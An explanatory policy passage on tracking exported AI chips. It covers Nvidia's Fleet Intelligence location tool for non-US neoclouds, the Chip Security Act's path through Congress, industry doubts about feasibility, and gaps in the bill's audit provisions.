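Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). It hasn't given a start date for the requirement. The tool covers about 100,000 GPUs, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is about 1.4% of the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells that Nvidia had shipped outside China by October 2025. The tool can locate a GPU to within about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish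 Norway from Brazil but not always Singapore from neighboring Johor, Malaysia.

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to ensure that advanced chips sent abroad are tracked by location or covered by ongoing inventory checks. Lawmakers introduced the bill in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. By July there was a move, denounced by Beijing, to add it and two other export-control bills to the annual defense bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

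Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the plan to include the chip bills in the defense bill on 3 December. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) describes this as the first time he had signaled support for the bills. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed to include them. As of 4 December, Congress had not passed the defense bill, so the tracking requirement was not law.

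In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could implement the rules, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

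How much the law would help with a national count depends on what the Commerce Department chooses to require. The version that the House committee passed would give the department up to a year to impose a security mechanism and let it choose among several types. One option is "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Rehman (2026) criticizes this option in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* because the text doesn't say that the checks must be random or at short notice. If owners know when inspectors are coming, the sampling calculation no longer works.

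The committee's text also covers re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it could apply to sales of second-hand chips as well as new ones. It doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, where most of the world's AI computing power has gone. An agreement with China would require the American government to declare those chips and open them to inspection too.
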